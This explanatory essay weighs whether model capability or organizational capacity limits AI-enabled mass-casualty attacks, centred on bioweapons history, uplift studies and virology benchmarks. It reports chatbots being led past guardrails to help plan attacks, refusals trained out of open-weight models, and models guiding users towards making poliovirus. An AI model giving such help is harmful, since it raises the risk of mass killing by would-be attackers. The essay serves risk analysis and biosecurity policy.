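# Organizational Capacity versus Model Capability as the Bottleneck in AI Misuse

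## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for example to plan an attack, break into a computer network or build a weapon. Researchers who study its most severe forms mostly agree that AI could help people kill on a large scale. They disagree about the main bottleneck today, meaning the factor whose improvement would most increase the chance or scale of harm. Some think it is model capability, because models may not yet have enough knowledge or skill. Others think it is organizational capacity, because few groups that want to cause mass death can recruit, train and hide the people the work requires. A third camp expects capable models to take over much of the work that once needed a group.

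Which safeguards make sense depends on whether model capability or organizational capacity is the bottleneck. Large AI developers publish frontier safety policies, which are rules for testing their strongest models and guarding against severe misuse. Most of these policies contain capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that nearly all the published policies set such thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for cyberattacks. These thresholds make sense if model capability is the bottleneck. If organizational capacity is the bottleneck, a model could cross a threshold without adding much danger, and a group could become far more dangerous while every model stayed below it.

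The strongest models now outscore specialists on many tests, including tests of practical virology. Yet public reporting up to early December 2026 describes no mass-casualty attack that AI clearly made possible. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) treat such an event as a credible prospect and make nine predictions about how it may happen.

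"Made possible" is a stricter test than "involved". *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, 2026), published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. But people built bombs long before chatbots existed, and a cell that consulted one might have done as well without it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines the plots of 2025 and finds limited evidence that AI substantially improved their outcomes over what traditional methods would have achieved.

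### Models, people and groups

Model capability means what an AI system can do when a competent user asks it to and it does not refuse. The definition leaves out refusals because guardrails, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, affect who can use a capability but do not remove it. Guardrails can also fail. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes federal investigators who posed as ordinary users and got help with attack planning from four leading chatbots.

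Guardrails offer even less protection with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's files and run them, and nobody can recall them. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can update the filters, cut off a user or watch for abuse. It loses these controls once it publishes the files, and a skilled user can train the refusals away. Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so a capability that a company can police today will probably run unmonitored on private hardware fairly soon.

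Uplift is how much better someone does with an AI model than with only the resources they already have, such as web search. Researchers measure it in trials that give one group a model and another group only the ordinary resources. The result depends on who the participants are. A virologist gains little from an explanation of something she already knows, while a novice may learn a great deal from the same explanation and still be unable to act on it. Zhang argues that when two laboratories assume different attackers, each is "measuring a delta against a different zero", so nobody can compare their results.

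The novice in that example lacks tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from one another and that is hard to write down. (Someone can read every book on violin technique and still not be able to play.) Zhang uses the sociologist Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge into three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not, out of secrecy or because nobody asked. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like a steady hand. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a working group, and a newcomer picks it up only by joining in. This division is more useful for thinking about AI than the general term because a model's help differs by kind. A model can plausibly supply the weak kind. It can coach someone through the somatic kind, but the person still has to practise. The communal kind is about organization as much as skill, which is one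 reason the two are easy to confuse.

Organizational capacity is a group's ability to divide labour, train people, keep knowledge, recover from failure and stay hidden while it works. Zhang's scale runs from one to four people who do everything themselves up to an institution of a hundred or more that keeps its knowledge when any one member leaves. Headcount is only a rough guide to capacity. A hundred sympathizers in a chat channel may have almost none, because they don't train, check or rely on one another.

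Absorptive capacity, a related term from the study of business, is an organization's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the term its usual meaning in 1990, in work on how firms learn from research done elsewhere. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the organization already knows, so a firm with no background in a field will struggle to profit from new knowledge about it. They also argued that an organization's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its members' abilities, because knowledge has to get from the people who understand it to the people who need it.

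If violent groups resemble firms in this respect, a better model should help strong groups more than weak ones, but it is not obvious that they do. The firms of 1990 learned from journals, patents and new hires, none of which could answer a follow-up question at the reader's level. A chatbot can, so prior knowledge may be less necessary than it used to be.

### Four barriers under one name

People who doubt that AI adds much danger often appeal to "real-world barriers". The phrase conflates at least four things: an individual's practical skill, a group's organization, access to materials, and intent. Access to materials includes equipment, premises and the money to pay for them. Intent means wanting to cause mass death and continuing to want it through months of dull and frightening work.

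Researchers sometimes treat these separately. Zhang lists skill, organization and infrastructure separately in a six-part description of threat actors, meaning people or groups that might try to cause harm. Kempkey and colleagues treat intent as a separate barrier, because a group that depends on local goodwill may lose recruits, resources and legitimacy if it kills indiscriminately.

Evidence about one of the four is not evidence about another. If novices fail at a laboratory task even with a model's help, the result is evidence about individual skill, but it does not show whether five skilled people could work together for a year without one of them telling an outsider. An arrest at the point of purchase shows that controls on materials worked, but it reveals little about whether the buyer could have used what he bought.

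Arguments from history need the same care. Kempkey and colleagues point out that decades of freely available bomb-making manuals produced no surge in sophisticated attacks, which they attribute mainly to barriers to execution. They may well be right, but the absence of a surge does not establish it. The record would look much the same if the manuals were bad, if the police caught most readers early, or if hardly anyone who read them wanted to kill. AI would affect each of these differently. It could quickly fix a bad manual, but it has no comparably direct way to make someone want to commit mass murder, although it might encourage someone who already does.

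### From attempts to harm

Risk analysts commonly break the harm from attacks into three factors:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often people try, the success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is how much harm a successful attempt does. Kempkey and colleagues apply the formula to catastrophic terrorism and call it standard in risk assessment.

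Insurers use a similar formula. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) models total losses up to time *t* as a sum, X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simple version, where the size of a loss does not depend on how many events occur, the average total is the average number of events times the average loss. If people make *a* attempts a year and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of events in *t* years is *a* × *p* × *t*, so the average total depends on the same three factors as before. Unlike the shorter formula, the sum also captures the spread of losses. This matters because a government would prepare very differently for a thousand attacks that kill ten people each than for one attack that kills ten thousand, although the total is the same.

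AI could change any of the factors. For AI-assisted planning in the near term, Kempkey and colleagues judge that a rise in attempts and a rise in the success rate are each "a realistic possibility", and that a rise in severity is unlikely. They estimate only the direction of change, not its size. The factors also influence one another. Someone who thinks a plan is hopeless does not start on it, so a chatbot that makes success look more likely could raise the number of attempts even if it did not improve the real odds.

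Most of the argument about bottlenecks concerns the success rate, and understanding it requires splitting success into stages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces several kinds of AI catastrophe step by step, from a source of danger to the final harm. When a person or group takes those steps in pursuit of a goal, the result is a threat model, which states explicitly who might cause a harm, by what steps, and what obstacles they face.

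Here is a small one. **All the numbers are invented**, and serve only to show how the reasoning works. An attack needs four things to go right:

- knowledge of what to do: 0.2
- acquisition of materials: 0.5
- skilled execution: 0.1
- coordination and secrecy: 0.2

Each number is the probability that a stage succeeds, given that the stages before it did. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500. Suppose the attackers get an AI model that explains things very well, and it raises the probability for the knowledge stage from 0.2 to 0.8. The chance of success becomes 0.008, or one in 125. Someone worried about AI will say that the danger has quadrupled, and someone less worried will say that 124 attempts in 125 still fail, but both are right and they have not yet disagreed.

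### Three ways to combine the stages

The calculation above multiplied the probabilities of the four stages, so a proportional gain at any stage raises the overall chance of success by the same proportion. The stages differ only in how much they can still improve, since no probability can exceed 1. Perfect knowledge would multiply the chance of success by 5, perfect acquisition by 2, perfect execution by 10, and perfect coordination and secrecy by 5. "Bottleneck" then means the stage where the largest achievable improvement remains. Execution has the most room to improve here, but if AI can do little to improve a person's hands-on skill, execution is not the bottleneck for someone relying on a chatbot.

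Multiplication suits steps that an attempt either passes or fails, but some processes are limited by their weakest stage, as a production line is by its slowest machine. If attacks work this way, the limit in the example is skilled execution, at 0.1. Raising knowledge to 0.8 would then change nothing. Better execution would help, but only until it reached 0.2, when knowledge and coordination would also become limits.

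The remaining possibility is substitution, where AI stands in for people. This is plausible because of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. An agent might keep the records, plan the schedule and check the work, and each accomplice it replaces is one fewer person who could inform on the others. Suppose AI raises knowledge to 0.8 as before and also raises coordination and secrecy from 0.2 to 0.6. The chance of success is still the product of the stages, which is now 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.024, or about one in 42.

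| Assumption | Success without AI | Success with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages multiply, AI lifts knowledge | 0.002 | 0.008 | 4 times |
| Weakest stage decides, AI lifts knowledge | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |
| Stages multiply, AI lifts knowledge and coordination | 0.002 | 0.024 | 12 times |

(The weakest-stage row starts from a different level because it follows a different rule. Only the last column allows a fair comparison.)

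The three views in dispute roughly match these three rows. People who see model capability as the bottleneck reason as if the stages multiply and knowledge has plenty of room to improve. People who see organization as the bottleneck reason as if the weakest stage determines the outcome, though they would usually give coordination the lowest number. People who expect AI to do a group's work are describing substitution. The match is rough partly because hardly anyone in the debate states a rule. Someone who multiplies the stages but puts coordination at 0.01 will also call organization the bottleneck, because coordination could still improve a hundredfold.

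The example also understates the value of organization, because it gives everyone a single try. A group that can survive failure gets several. If each try at skilled execution works with probability 0.1, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Replacing 0.1 with 0.65 raises the overall chance of success from 0.002 to 0.013 without any AI, which is more than the 0.008 that came from better knowledge. But ten tries take longer and give the police more chances to detect the group. If that lowered the probability for coordination and secrecy from 0.2 to about 0.12, the persistent group would do no better than the well-informed one with a single try.

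The absence of attacks so far proves little when attempts are rare, as the invented numbers illustrate. Suppose ten groups try in a decade. The probability that all ten fail is 98 percent if each has a 0.002 chance of success, 92 percent if the chance is 0.008, and 78 percent if it is 0.024. Ten failures would therefore favour 0.002 over 0.024 by odds of only five to four. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience.

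## The case that organization is the bottleneck

In 2008 an American commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack with such a weapon, most likely a biological one, by 2013, but none occurred. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, links the prediction to a "standard narrative" in which dangerous microbes are easy to find and scientific progress keeps reducing the skill needed to use them. He admits he presented that narrative in countless lectures. The book he was reviewing is the main statement of the opposite view.

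Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues that microbes, equipment and scientific papers are comparatively easy to get, but the expertise to use them is hard to build. She made this argument first in a 2012 article and then at length in a 2014 book, both titled *Barriers to bioweapons*. In her account, the barrier is knowledge, and organization matters because it determines whether a group can acquire that knowledge and keep it.

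She thinks analysts went wrong by borrowing from the study of nuclear weapons. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which require large, conspicuous plants to produce, so tracking materials is a sensible way to track a nuclear programme. Biological materials have many civilian uses and are widely sold. Analysts who judge biological weapons programmes by access to materials therefore find no barrier at the start and conclude that there are none later.

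### How a group learns, and how secrecy gets in the way

The argument starts from tacit knowledge. Living organisms respond to their surroundings and to how people handle them, and no manual covers every case, so people learn the work largely by trial and error. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that experience with one organism helps little with another, so a group that fails with its first choice and switches must start almost from the beginning.

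Civilian expertise doesn't carry over easily to weapons work. When the Soviet Union set up a virology institute called Vector in the 1970s, it recruited leading specialists. Even with training from experienced weapons scientists from another institute, they needed about five years to learn the work. Veterans of the American programme, which had no such teachers, said it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

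In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had made poliovirus from scratch, and many people took this as proof that terrorists could soon do the same. Kathleen Vogel found that much of the experiment depended on a routine preparatory step that only some people in the laboratory could do well. A visiting researcher from Belgium learned it after about a year but couldn't repeat it when he returned home, possibly because the local water was different.

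The argument is also that much of this knowledge belongs to teams, because no single member understands the whole process. A weapon goes through research, the design of a production process, production, testing and engineering for delivery. Different specialists handle each stage, and they must keep consulting one another because a change at one stage disrupts the others. One Soviet institute sent another a sample of an anthrax weapon it had developed, with 400 pages of documentation. The second institute tried for two years and could not produce it. The developers then came in person, and it still took three more years. The team had to rework the process for its new setting, so the final weapon differed from the original.

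Whether such knowledge accumulates depends on management. People have to work close together, move between units and trust what colleagues tell them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley illustrates the role of trust with a case from physics that Harry Collins studied. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported such good measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the Soviet physicists showed a British laboratory the trick, which was to grease a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The British scientists needed about a year to match the results, and they might have given up sooner if they hadn't watched someone succeed.

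Fear has the opposite effect. In the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, and in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, managers punished failure severely, so staff reported false results. Interruptions also do damage, because tacit skill fades without practice. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), published by H-Diplo, a scholarly network for diplomatic history, collects reviews of the book and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply. In his review, the historian Alex Spelling highlights her example of a foam used in the warheads of American Trident missiles. So many specialists had retired by the early 2000s that the government struggled, at rising cost, to make the material again. A small group that relies on a few key members is much more exposed to such a loss than a nuclear power.

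Secrecy then reduces the exchange that all of this depends on. A covert programme divides people into compartments, spreads them over separate sites and tells each of them as little as possible. Ten people who may all talk to each other form 45 pairs, but only 21 pairs can still talk if the group is split into two cells of five with a single contact between them. If one cell does research and the other production, the split removes almost all contact between the two, which is the contact that matters most. Soviet officials deliberately left out such links, and the programme had repeated trouble moving from laboratory samples to larger quantities.

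Secrecy also affects who gets the job, because leaders who fear informers appoint people they trust, and those people may know little about the work. Better protection from the police therefore usually means slower learning. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley values the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, even though it has no inspectors, because it drove the remaining programmes underground, where they worked less well.

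After 1991 Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes, for fear that they would sell their skills abroad. Vogel, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, argues that researchers understood this "brain drain" poorly, and studies it by asking how people produce and transfer technical knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought the payments sensible, but the interviews persuaded her that they could backfire at institutes where the important knowledge was communal, because the payments kept whole teams together, often working on the same organisms as before.

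### Four state programmes

The book tests the argument on four state programmes and on Aum Shinrikyo. The American and Soviet programmes were the largest.

| Programme | Time and money | What it achieved | Faults she blames |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 27 years, about $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs using half a dozen agents | Low priority, divided authority, repeated reorganization |
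| Soviet | About 60 years, an estimated $35 billion | Several weapons based on known agents, none based on engineered ones | Fragmentation, secrecy, political interference |
| Iraqi | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their contents | Loyalty placed above competence, violent interference, interruptions |
| South African | 12 years, over $30 million | Poisons for assassination | Self-serving leadership, unqualified appointees, secrecy |

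The American bioweapons programme could draw on scientists from leading universities, and it did not have to hide from treaty inspectors or foreign police. It struggled because about a dozen agencies had a say in it and nobody defended it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose chapter title sums up the result as "scientific progress, operational failure", contrasts it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and where General Leslie Groves kept political and military leaders informed and funding steady. Without anyone in that role, biological projects stopped and started.

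The Soviet programme employed thousands of people at hundreds of facilities. By these figures it cost fifty times as much as the American one, and it began about twenty years earlier. Yet she judges that the two had reached a similar level by the 1960s. In its last two decades the Soviet programme expanded enormously to make weapons from genetically engineered microbes, but that work never got past the exploratory stage. She blames barriers between institutes, shortages in the Soviet economy, and constant meddling by the Communist Party and the KGB.

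Iraq's biological weapons program had only about a hundred people. Some of its scientists were competent in other fields (one was a cancer specialist), and the regime later replaced competent people with loyal ones. In South Africa, the program's director, Wouter Basson, was completely free of political and military control and, by one account, used that freedom to enrich himself. A dentist ran one of the facilities because he was loyal to Basson.

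Some of these cases are much better evidence about organization than others. Iraq had both poor management and the wrong specialists, so we cannot tell from its failure which mattered more. The Soviet case is more informative. The programme had plenty of money, materials and trained scientists, so a shortage of any of them is unlikely to explain its disappointing results. But genetic engineering was a young science in the 1970s and 1980s, and even a well-run programme might have failed at it.

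The South African verdict is open to dispute. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who took part in the roundtable, points out that the programme's main task was to supply weapons for assassination, and that it supplied them to death squads, which used them extensively. He grants that the programme as it stood could not have achieved anything more ambitious, but argues that its masters would have built it differently if they had wanted that.

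### How far the sources carry the argument

*Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on long interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, as well as archives and other historical documents. Interviews suit the subject because tacit knowledge is, by definition, not written down. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian bioweapons veteran whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he answered that of course they could. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of more knowledge or another specialist the terrorists would need, and by the end he had decided that it was not so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way.

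This is good evidence that experts forget how much they know, but weaker evidence about what is possible. A specialist asked to go through a process in detail will describe the requirements of the one he used, and these veterans had worked for a state making weapons for an army. A cruder method might have fewer requirements. The veterans were also recalling events from decades earlier.

The choice of cases creates a bigger difficulty. None of the five programmes did as well as its sponsors hoped, and the book has no well-organized biological programme for comparison. Almost any large organization has rivalries, reorganizations and bad appointments, so a researcher who looks for such faults in a disappointing programme will find some. The book's example of success is the Manhattan Project, which was also secret but worked on a different kind of weapon. Robert Oppenheimer, its director at Los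 Alamos, kept bureaucracy to a minimum and encouraged different parts of the project to work together. This suggests that secrecy does less harm when the whole group is hidden from outsiders but its members can talk freely to each other, an arrangement that may suit a remote government laboratory better than a cell in a city. The sample also cannot include any programme that worked well and stayed hidden.

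Hymans asks how the Soviet programme accomplished anything if it was organized as badly as the book maintains. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by letting scientists escape Moscow's attention, while the Iraqis could not escape Saddam Hussein's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies in the roundtable that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, and that the progress came from a few institute directors and politicians who overcame the system. She adds that South African scientists had ample autonomy and achieved little.

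The South African example shows that autonomy isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that autonomy made no difference in the Soviet Union. And once the theory allows that exceptional directors can overcome bad organization, it can explain good results as well as bad ones. Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist among the reviewers, had hoped for a table comparing every programme on every factor, as a first step towards finding out which factors were necessary and which were sufficient. She replied that the factors interact in complex ways that a table might oversimplify. That may be true, but it leaves the theory better at explaining a programme afterwards than at predicting whether a particular group will succeed.

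Other scholars who have studied much the same history are more worried. Gregory Koblentz, describing his book *Living Weapons* for Rorotoko, draws on the same four countries and on the obstacles that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda faced. He expects biological weapons to keep threatening international security until defences against them improve.

### Whether a terrorist needs a military weapon

Armies want weapons they can store, aim and use without killing their own soldiers, but terrorists can do without most of that. Hymans argues that the book's own evidence makes mass killing look easier than producing a battlefield weapon. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk, and he thinks it might have killed tens of thousands of people had the wind been blowing towards the town. Yet the Soviet Union kept struggling for years to turn anthrax into the weapon it wanted. He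 also complains that the book never makes clear what counts as success.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defined a working weapon, in a footnote, as one that can "produce mass casualty effects, not simply highly localized contamination". By that standard the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, even though their armies were dissatisfied, and Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo failed. She says Sverdlovsk was an accident with an agent still under development, and an agent is not a weapon until someone has found a way to deliver it.

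Her definition answers the charge of vagueness but does less to address Hymans's worry, since an accident harms people downwind whether or not the agent had finished development. But Sverdlovsk is a poor guide to what a small group could do, because the material came from a state programme with decades of experience. The leak shows only that such a programme could cause mass death before it had met its own military standard.

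The definition also leaves out cruder attacks. The Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, made hundreds of people ill with salmonella in 1984. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley excludes this attack because it did not involve a mass-casualty weapon and was not meant to. That is reasonable in a book about weapons of mass destruction, but it means her conclusions apply to large-scale attacks. Smaller attacks may require much less organization.

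Philip Egert, a researcher in science and technology studies, thinks terrorists may be in an even worse position to develop biological weapons than the book suggests. They may lack a steady supply of electricity, and a long and uncertain biological project seems a poor choice when they have cheaper and more reliable ways to kill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees with most of this. She notes that Aum Shinrikyo, with its money and permanent facilities, was more like a state than like most terrorist groups.

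Although the work is hard, Montgomery firmly rejects the idea of leaving hostile groups to waste their time on it. She argues that the weapons are difficult but possible to make, that intelligence agencies have a poor record of judging who is close, and that a group left alone gets the stability it needs to learn. She would rather publicize how hard the work is, to discourage groups from starting. Egert quotes from the book a remark by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud about how simple such weapons were to make.

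### New tools and AI

Biotechnology has become much easier since the programmes in the book ended. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asks whether claims about tacit knowledge will hold for tools like CRISPR, which appeared when the book was nearly finished and made gene editing far quicker and more precise. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people predicted designer babies and new weapons when CRISPR arrived, but that scientists were still learning how it worked ten years later.

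She applies the same argument to AI. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of the interview, new tools bring new problems, and users need new expertise to solve them. A machine may speed up one task, but when the result is wrong, somebody has to work out whether the fault lies with the machine, the material or the person, and a novice can't. She mentions a former student who studied the machines that laboratories use to copy DNA and found that even this standard equipment automated only one step.

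She is equally unimpressed by designs on paper. Researchers had reported that an AI drug-discovery system could propose tens of thousands of toxic molecules, and she points out that nobody had made any of them. Her favourite comparisons are with nuclear weapons programmes. Libya and Iraq both obtained uranium centrifuges, which she says were later found still in their crates because nobody knew how to use them. The Soviet Union got details of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but its first-rate physicists ended up redoing the calculations they had hoped to skip.

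Some of her argument is dated. The interview comes from the early years of ChatGPT, and she emphasizes its tendency to invent facts and quotations, but models have improved greatly since then. The comparison with centrifuges is also imperfect, because a centrifuge in a crate cannot answer questions about how to assemble it. The first step of her argument is directly challenged by the view of Harvard University's Belfer Center that language models can help people make up for missing knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire.

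Her interviewer raised a similar challenge, asking about an automated laboratory assistant that could look at a dish of cells and tell the user whether they were healthy. She doubted that anyone could build one, because a human would always have to be involved somewhere. She would worry more about a technology that made microbes behave predictably, since their unpredictability is why experience matters so much. The interviewer also observed that most of her points suggest a delay rather than a permanent barrier, which she did not really dispute. She said she could not claim that AI would never help anyone make a biological weapon. Instead of going "from zero to 100" with each invention, she asked for estimates of how much a given tool helps a given user, whether half a percent or ten percent.

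*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, a more recent statement of the position, argues that assessments of AI overrate written knowledge and underrate the organizational work of joining the stages and keeping a team and its equipment going. A model could improve every stage separately and still leave that work undone.

If organization is the bottleneck, better models should help groups that already have relevant training, steady funding and members who trust one another, but do little for everyone else. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sorts weapons workers into novices, such as those in Aum Shinrikyo; people with expertise in a related field, whom Iraq and South Africa mostly had; and people with direct experience, whom she says only the two superpowers had. If she is right, AI should matter most for a group of trained scientists who lack weapons experience but have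 decent management. Some governments fit that description, but few terrorist groups do.

It would be strong evidence against the prediction if untrained people working with a model could complete several linked stages of difficult laboratory work. Success at a single task would be weaker evidence, because the view is about how stages and people are coordinated.

AI may weaken the secrecy part of the argument most. Members of a covert programme learn slowly because they cannot ask experts for help. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can ask it anything without telling another person. How much this helps depends on how often a model can put the missing knowledge into words.

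## The case that model capability is the bottleneck

People who see model capability as the bottleneck usually start by observing that few people want to kill on a large scale, few know how, and almost no one is in both groups. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that a sufficiently capable model would supply the missing knowledge by giving every determined user an expert adviser. Karnofsky's example is a person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. If a model gave that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, for instance more than one in ten, Karnofsky would want its developer to have strong safeguards in place.

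Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, suspects that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a stable personality, and so has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill people usually lacks the discipline to acquire the skill. A model could supply the skill without the years of training that tend to filter such people out. (Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Karnofsky is married to its president, so both have a financial interest in how people see these risks.)

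Capable models could greatly increase the number of people who are both willing and able to attempt to cause a pandemic. Karnofsky cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants to cause a pandemic, whatever their training. The expected number among the 30,000 is then 0.03, so probably none of them wants to. If 300 million people have a model that can advise them, the expected number is 300. Even if each of the 300 had only a thousandth of an expert's chance of success, together they would pose ten times the danger that the experts do. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* makes a similar argument, starting from a few hundred virologists at top programmes, and concludes that wide access to their skills raises the probability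 of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that an amateur's chance of success is a thousandth of an expert's. Someone who thinks organization is the bottleneck would say that assembling a virus is only one of several stages, and that a lone amateur will almost never get through the rest. If an amateur's chance is instead a hundred-thousandth of an expert's, the 300 amateurs increase the existing danger by only a tenth.

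There may also be fewer than 300 people willing to go through with it. Amodei considers this the best objection to his view. Most disturbed people lack the patience for a project that takes months. A disease may also infect the attacker, and it doesn't fit the military fantasies that many disturbed people have. He answers that ideologically motivated terrorists do put in the time, citing the 9/11 hijackers. But the hijackers had al-Qaeda's money, training and leadership, so their patience is at least as good evidence that organization matters.

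Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which draws on interviews with biosecurity researchers, notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This shows that skill alone isn't enough for an attack. But Karnofsky already assumes that skilled people seldom want to do harm, and we can't infer from their restraint what would happen if people who want to do harm had the skill.

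### Practical troubleshooting

Karnofsky's argument works only if models can advise people about as well as an expert could, including when an experiment goes wrong. The early tests could not establish that. By 2023 the leading models had near-perfect scores on common multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge. But *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* recounts critics' objection that such tests measured only how well a model could repeat what anyone could find with Google.

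In the spring of 2025, the pandemic-preparedness nonprofit SecureBio introduced a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test, developed with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require an image. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Its designers wanted questions that would stump expert virologists even with internet access.

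According to *AI and biological risk*, a research summary, virologists averaged 22.1 percent on test questions within their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. o3 outscored 94 percent of the virologists when each was compared with it on questions matching that person's specialty.

Models have improved since then, though the most recent ones are hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent. Two slightly older models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, scored 59 and 55 percent, but Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on an earlier version of the test. Mythos 5.1 also passed Anthropic's threshold for notable capability on two longer virology tasks that require planning a complex process from beginning to end.

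Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that his team was shocked by o3's result. He thinks people may call this knowledge "tacit" because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. A model can draw on all those facts at once, so it may not need the experience.

Those who see organizational capacity as the bottleneck can reply that virologists who score 22 percent still run working laboratories, so the work must involve much that the test leaves out. Virologists at work can repeat an experiment, change one thing at a time, or ask a colleague. Each test question also describes the problem and gives the relevant details, whereas in a laboratory somebody has to notice the problem and decide which details to report.

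Anthropic asked some of its science fellows to plan a biological attack on paper with Mythos 5.1. The fellows found that they needed their expertise to frame questions that produced useful answers, and reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible. A laboratory trial with 153 novices likewise found no significant benefit from a mid-2025 model on the core tasks. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* concludes that it remains unclear what rising test scores mean for actual risk.

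### Whether tacit knowledge can be put into words

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case rests on tacit knowledge, and the most direct challenge to it comes from RAND, an American research organization. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by wrongly treating tacit knowledge as a barrier.

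They point out that knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. They break technical success down into elements, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and ask whether a language model could describe each one, rather than asking whether a person has "tacit knowledge". They think a model usually could. Amodei similarly compares a model to technical support, which can get someone through a computer problem they don't understand by asking what is on the screen and suggesting what to try next.

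Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a large bomb in 2011 without any scientific training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND paper, describes how he taught himself from online sources, chose among alternatives when his circumstances didn't match the instructions, and worked through a series of unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey argue that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory techniques for working with animal viruses.

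They then held dialogues with three 2024 models: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that all three gave accurate guidance on making live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, much as the New York researchers had done in 2002. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

The Norwegian case is good evidence that a persistent amateur can master difficult technical work alone. But he worked with chemicals, and the argument for tacit knowledge starts from the fact that living organisms respond to how people handle them. He is also only one success, and looking at successes leaves out everyone who tried something similar and gave up. Finally, he managed without AI. If the internet of 2011 was enough for a determined person, the barrier was lower than people thought, but a model also has less to add.

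The dialogues tested whether the instructions were accurate, not whether a novice could follow them. The Belgian visitor in Kathleen Vogel's poliovirus example had learned the difficult step in person and still failed at home. A model might well have helped by suggesting the local water as one of a dozen or so possible causes, but somebody would still have had to test them one by one.

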